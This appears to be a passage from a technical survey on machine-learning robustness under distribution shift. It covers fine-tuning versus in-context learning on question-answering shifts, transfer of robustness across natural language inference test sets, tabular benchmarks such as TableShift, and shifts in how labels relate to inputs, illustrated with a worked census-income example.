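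They compared several ways of adapting a language model to the task. A developer can add a new output layer that marks where the answer starts and ends, or train the model to write out the answer as text. In-context learning puts one or four solved examples into the prompt without changing any weights. The table gives the direction of each method's effective robustness, averaged over the 15 shifts.

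| Method | SQuAD examples used | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | None | Clearly positive |
| In-context learning | 1 or 4 | Clearly positive |
| Fine-tuning to write the answer | 16 to 1,024 | Positive |
| Fine-tuning to write the answer | All | Positive, but smaller |
| Fine-tuning a new output layer | 16 to 1,024 | About zero |
| Fine-tuning a new output layer | All | About zero (the baseline) |

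For the GPT models with more than a billion parameters, effective robustness fell steadily as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024, while SQuAD scores improved. CLIP similarly lost robustness when researchers fine-tuned it on ImageNet.

The zero-shot and in-context models weren't more accurate under shift than the best fine-tuned model. The best in-context model did about as well on the shifted sets as the fine-tuned model with the highest SQuAD score, but it was more than 10 points behind on SQuAD itself. Someone who has the SQuAD training data therefore has little reason not to fine-tune on it.

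Part of the effective robustness may also come from using SQuAD as the ID test set for models that never trained on it, the same problem Shi and colleagues found with CLIP. SQuAD has its own conventions, such as how much detail an answer should include, and models learn to follow them through fine-tuning.

Most other interventions made no visible difference. Three kinds of transformer followed the same trend after fine-tuning, and effective robustness did not depend strongly on size within the BERT and GPT-2 families. Training only a small share of the weights did not help, nor did RXF and FreeLB, two methods that use adversarial training.

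Results on some shifts differ from the average. On SearchQA, a set of quiz questions with search results as passages, zero-shot and in-context models had no advantage, except for two of the largest. The in-context tests cut each passage off after 200 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have removed the answer from some long passages. On DROP, which requires reasoning about numbers in a paragraph, scores rose slowly until models reached about 70 on SQuAD and quickly after that. A single straight line fitted to the DROP scores would give misleading values, as it does on ImageNet-A.

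### Transfer between language test sets

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, measured the transfer of robustness directly. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They used four sizes of OPT, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, and three sizes of OLMo2, with 7 to 32 billion. The procedure had four steps:

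1. Fine-tune a model on 32, 64 or 128 examples from SNLI, which is based on image captions, or from MNLI, which covers ten genres of speech and writing. Test it repeatedly during training on both datasets and on six others.
2. For each of the seven test sets that differ from the training data, fit a smooth curve that predicts accuracy from ID accuracy.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual accuracy at each point in training.
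4. Correlate the remainders for every pair of test sets, using three training runs.

Correlations between test sets followed no consistent pattern across models. Two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations didn't grow with model size, and changing the training data from SNLI to MNLI did not substantially change the overall picture.

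The final accuracies vary just as much. The table compares the largest model of each family after training on 128 SNLI examples. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy because Boglioni and colleagues left out sentence pairs labeled "neutral".

| Test set | OPT-30B | OLMo2-32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| RTE (general inference) | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| SciTail (science exams) | 76.8% | 60.7% |
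| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| HANS (adversarial) | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI (adversarial) | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| PAWS (adversarial) | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT-30B does well on MNLI but no better than guessing on PAWS, which contains pairs of sentences with nearly the same words in a different order. It beats OLMo2-32B by 16 points on SciTail but trails it by 20 points on PAWS. Testing only on SNLI, MNLI and RTE would make the two models look about equally robust.

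The correlations are weaker evidence than these accuracies. If a model's accuracy on a test set stays near 50% throughout training, its remainders are mostly noise and could correlate positively or negatively with anything else. The correlations are also measured across moments in one training run, not across interventions. Better pre-training data could still improve accuracy on many test sets at once, even if accuracies fluctuate independently while a given model trains.

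The study covers a single task, and three of its test sets contain adversarial rather than natural shifts. Some models hardly learned the task from the small training sets. OLMo2-13B, for example, reached only 61.2% on MNLI after training on 128 of its examples. The results come from models released in 2022 and 2024, none with more than 32 billion parameters.

### When is a text new to a language model?

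In these experiments, "out-of-distribution" means different from the fine-tuning data. As with CLIP and drawings, the pre-training data may have included similar material, or the test questions themselves.

Boglioni and colleagues tried to check for this with two tests for signs of memorised text in a model's outputs. The results were inconclusive in most cases, although they suggest that the models had not simply memorised the test sets. OLMo2's pre-training data are public, but searching such a large collection was harder than the team expected. When a developer keeps a model's pre-training data private, outsiders can't search the data at all, so they have no good basis for calling a public test set shifted.

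Comparing two ways of fine-tuning the same model avoids some of this uncertainty because both versions start from the same pre-training. The comparison can show which method preserves more accuracy, but not whether that accuracy comes from general skill or from earlier exposure to the test material.

### Fifteen shifts in tabular data

In tabular data, each row describes one case, such as a patient or a household, and each column gives one fact about it. Neural networks have no clear advantage on this kind of data. Gradient-boosted trees, such as XGBoost, are among the strongest methods. They add up the predictions of many small decision trees.

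*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) tested 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. The accuracy of well-tuned boosted trees dropped by 1.3 points when predicting income in a new region, but by 34.5 points when predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer their next question correctly.

Across all tasks and methods, ID accuracy and accuracy under shift correlated at 0.81. This figure pools 15 tasks, so it partly reflects that some tasks are harder than others both before and after the shift. A close fit among many models on a single shift would be much stronger evidence for a baseline line.

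No method consistently beat the boosted trees. The domain-generalisation and robust-optimisation methods lost less accuracy under shift, but only because their in-distribution accuracy was lower, and their accuracy under shift did not improve. Relative to the trend for ordinary models, they would have positive effective robustness but no gain in relative robustness, so a developer would have no reason to use them.

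The size of the accuracy drop was most closely related to changes in how common each label was. In-distribution accuracy and these changes together explained about 99% of the variance in accuracy under shift. But methods designed for such changes didn't remove the drop, and they often lowered accuracy on both in-distribution and shifted data.

### The same inputs with different labels

The joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ has two factors:

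$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$$

A shift can change the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, or the relation between inputs and label, $P(y\mid x)$. In image classification, this relation is fairly stable, because a photograph of a teapot usually has the same label wherever someone took it. In census data, the relation may change between places, because the records omit much of what determines a person's income and those missing factors may differ.

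Suppose a model predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 using only whether they have a degree. In both the source state and the target state, half of the people have a degree. But 80% of people in the source state work in a high-wage industry, compared with 20% in the target state, and the data don't record this.

| | Share earning over $50,000, high-wage industry | Share, other industries | Overall share in source | Overall share in target |
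|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 80% | 30% | 70% | 40% |
| No degree | 30% | 5% | 25% | 10% |

1. The best rule for the source predicts a high income for everyone with a degree and a low one for everyone else. It is right for 72.5% of people there.
2. In the target, the same rule is right for 40% of people with degrees and 90% of those without, or 65% overall. Predicting a low income for everyone would be right 75% of the time.
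3. More data from the source would only give more precise estimates of the 70% and the 25%. A larger model would learn the same rule, because the input has only two possible values and the rule is already the best one for the source.
4. If someone adds the industry to the data, the best rule predicts a high income only for people with degrees in high-wage industries. This rule is best in both states, and is right for 76.5% of people in the source and 81% in the target.

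Adding the missing column turns a change in the relation between inputs and label into a change in the inputs, which a model can handle if it has seen enough examples of each combination of inputs. Labelled examples from the target would also help. If a developer asks 16 people in the target population who have degrees about their incomes, there is about a 72% chance that most will report a low one. That majority would correct the rule.

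Unlabeled data may not reveal a change in how outcomes depend on inputs. *Explanation Shift* (2022) gives a simple example in which an outcome depends on two inputs with different weights, and the shift swaps the weights. The inputs stay exactly the same, and if both have the same mean, so does the overall distribution of outcomes. Only the pairing of inputs with outcomes changes, which can't be seen without labels. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) makes the general point that learning about new data requires something to stay the same between the new data and the training data.

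### How common are these shifts?

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a way to divide a loss of accuracy between the two causes. It compares the source and target on a third distribution $S$, made up of inputs that are common in both. Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's expected error on input $x$ with labels from the source, and $R_Q(x)$ its expected error with labels from the target. The rise in error is then

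$$\big(E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]\big)+\big(E_S[R_Q]-E_S[R_P]\big)+\big(E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]\big)$$

The middle bracket keeps the inputs fixed and changes only the labels, so it measures the change in the relation between inputs and labels. The other two brackets measure the change in the inputs. In the income example, the inputs don't change, and the middle bracket accounts for the whole 7.5-point loss.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this method to shifts between places and years. Among 169 source-target pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, they attribute most of the drop to the relation in either 80% or 87.2% of pairs (the paper gives both figures). They also trained 22 methods with 200 settings each and fitted a line to source and target accuracy for seven shifts.

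| Shift | Drop (points) | Share due to the relation | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
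| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The line fits much better for the two shifts that mainly affect the inputs, although the team created one of them artificially by resampling Californians by age. Among the other five, the fit doesn't get steadily worse as the share due to the relation grows. On the traffic data, the line has an $R^2$ of 0.04, so it gives no useful baseline, much as on Camelyon17.

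A good fit can also be misleading. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on numerical representations that language models had produced from census rows. Some classifiers gave the same answer for every person, so their accuracy equalled the share of people for whom that answer was correct. Including them could make the fit to the accuracy line look stronger than it was.

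Gardner and colleagues found no clear link between the size of the drop and changes in the relation, which seems to contradict these results. But the two studies use different shifts, and their categories overlap. In the income example, the share of people with high incomes falls from 47.5% to 25% purely because the relation changes. Gardner and colleagues would record this as a large change in the labels, while Liu and colleagues would record it as a large change in the relation.

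Gardner and colleagues also suggest, tentatively, that input changes cause the drops in accuracy that label changes and ID accuracy don't explain. Their evidence is that a model's predictions changed most where the inputs changed most. But a fixed model's predictions depend only on its inputs, so they would change with the inputs even if the relation between inputs and labels had changed completely.

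The two lines of work agree on robust training methods. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version of the study by Liu and colleagues, compared 45 methods on 172 pairs from eight datasets. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of underlying model and its settings mattered more than the set of possible shifts that a robust method was trained to handle.

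### Adding information about the target

A pre-trained language model might supply some of what a table leaves out, since its training text includes information about places and occupations. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, using 7,650 pairs of US states across three of the census tasks. They wrote each row out as text, used a language model to turn the text into a list of numbers, and trained a small neural network on those numbers.

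The table shows the share of pairs on which this approach beat every other method, counting only pairs where the best method led by more than one point. In the last column, the small network was also trained on 32 labelled examples from the target state.

| Task | Source data only | With 32 target examples |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Moving home | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

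The first column does use some target data, because the team chose the settings with 32 labelled target examples. On the insurance task, training on target examples raised the score by 1.2 points on average, but by 5.4 points on the 500 pairs with the worst shifts. New labels evidently help most where the old relation is least reliable, as the income example suggests.

Zeng and colleagues also gave the network a Wikipedia description of each state's economy. On the insurance task, this added 1.4 points on average and 1.7 points on the worst 500 pairs. With 64 labelled target examples, training on half and choosing settings with the other half worked better on two of the three tasks than using all 64 to choose settings.
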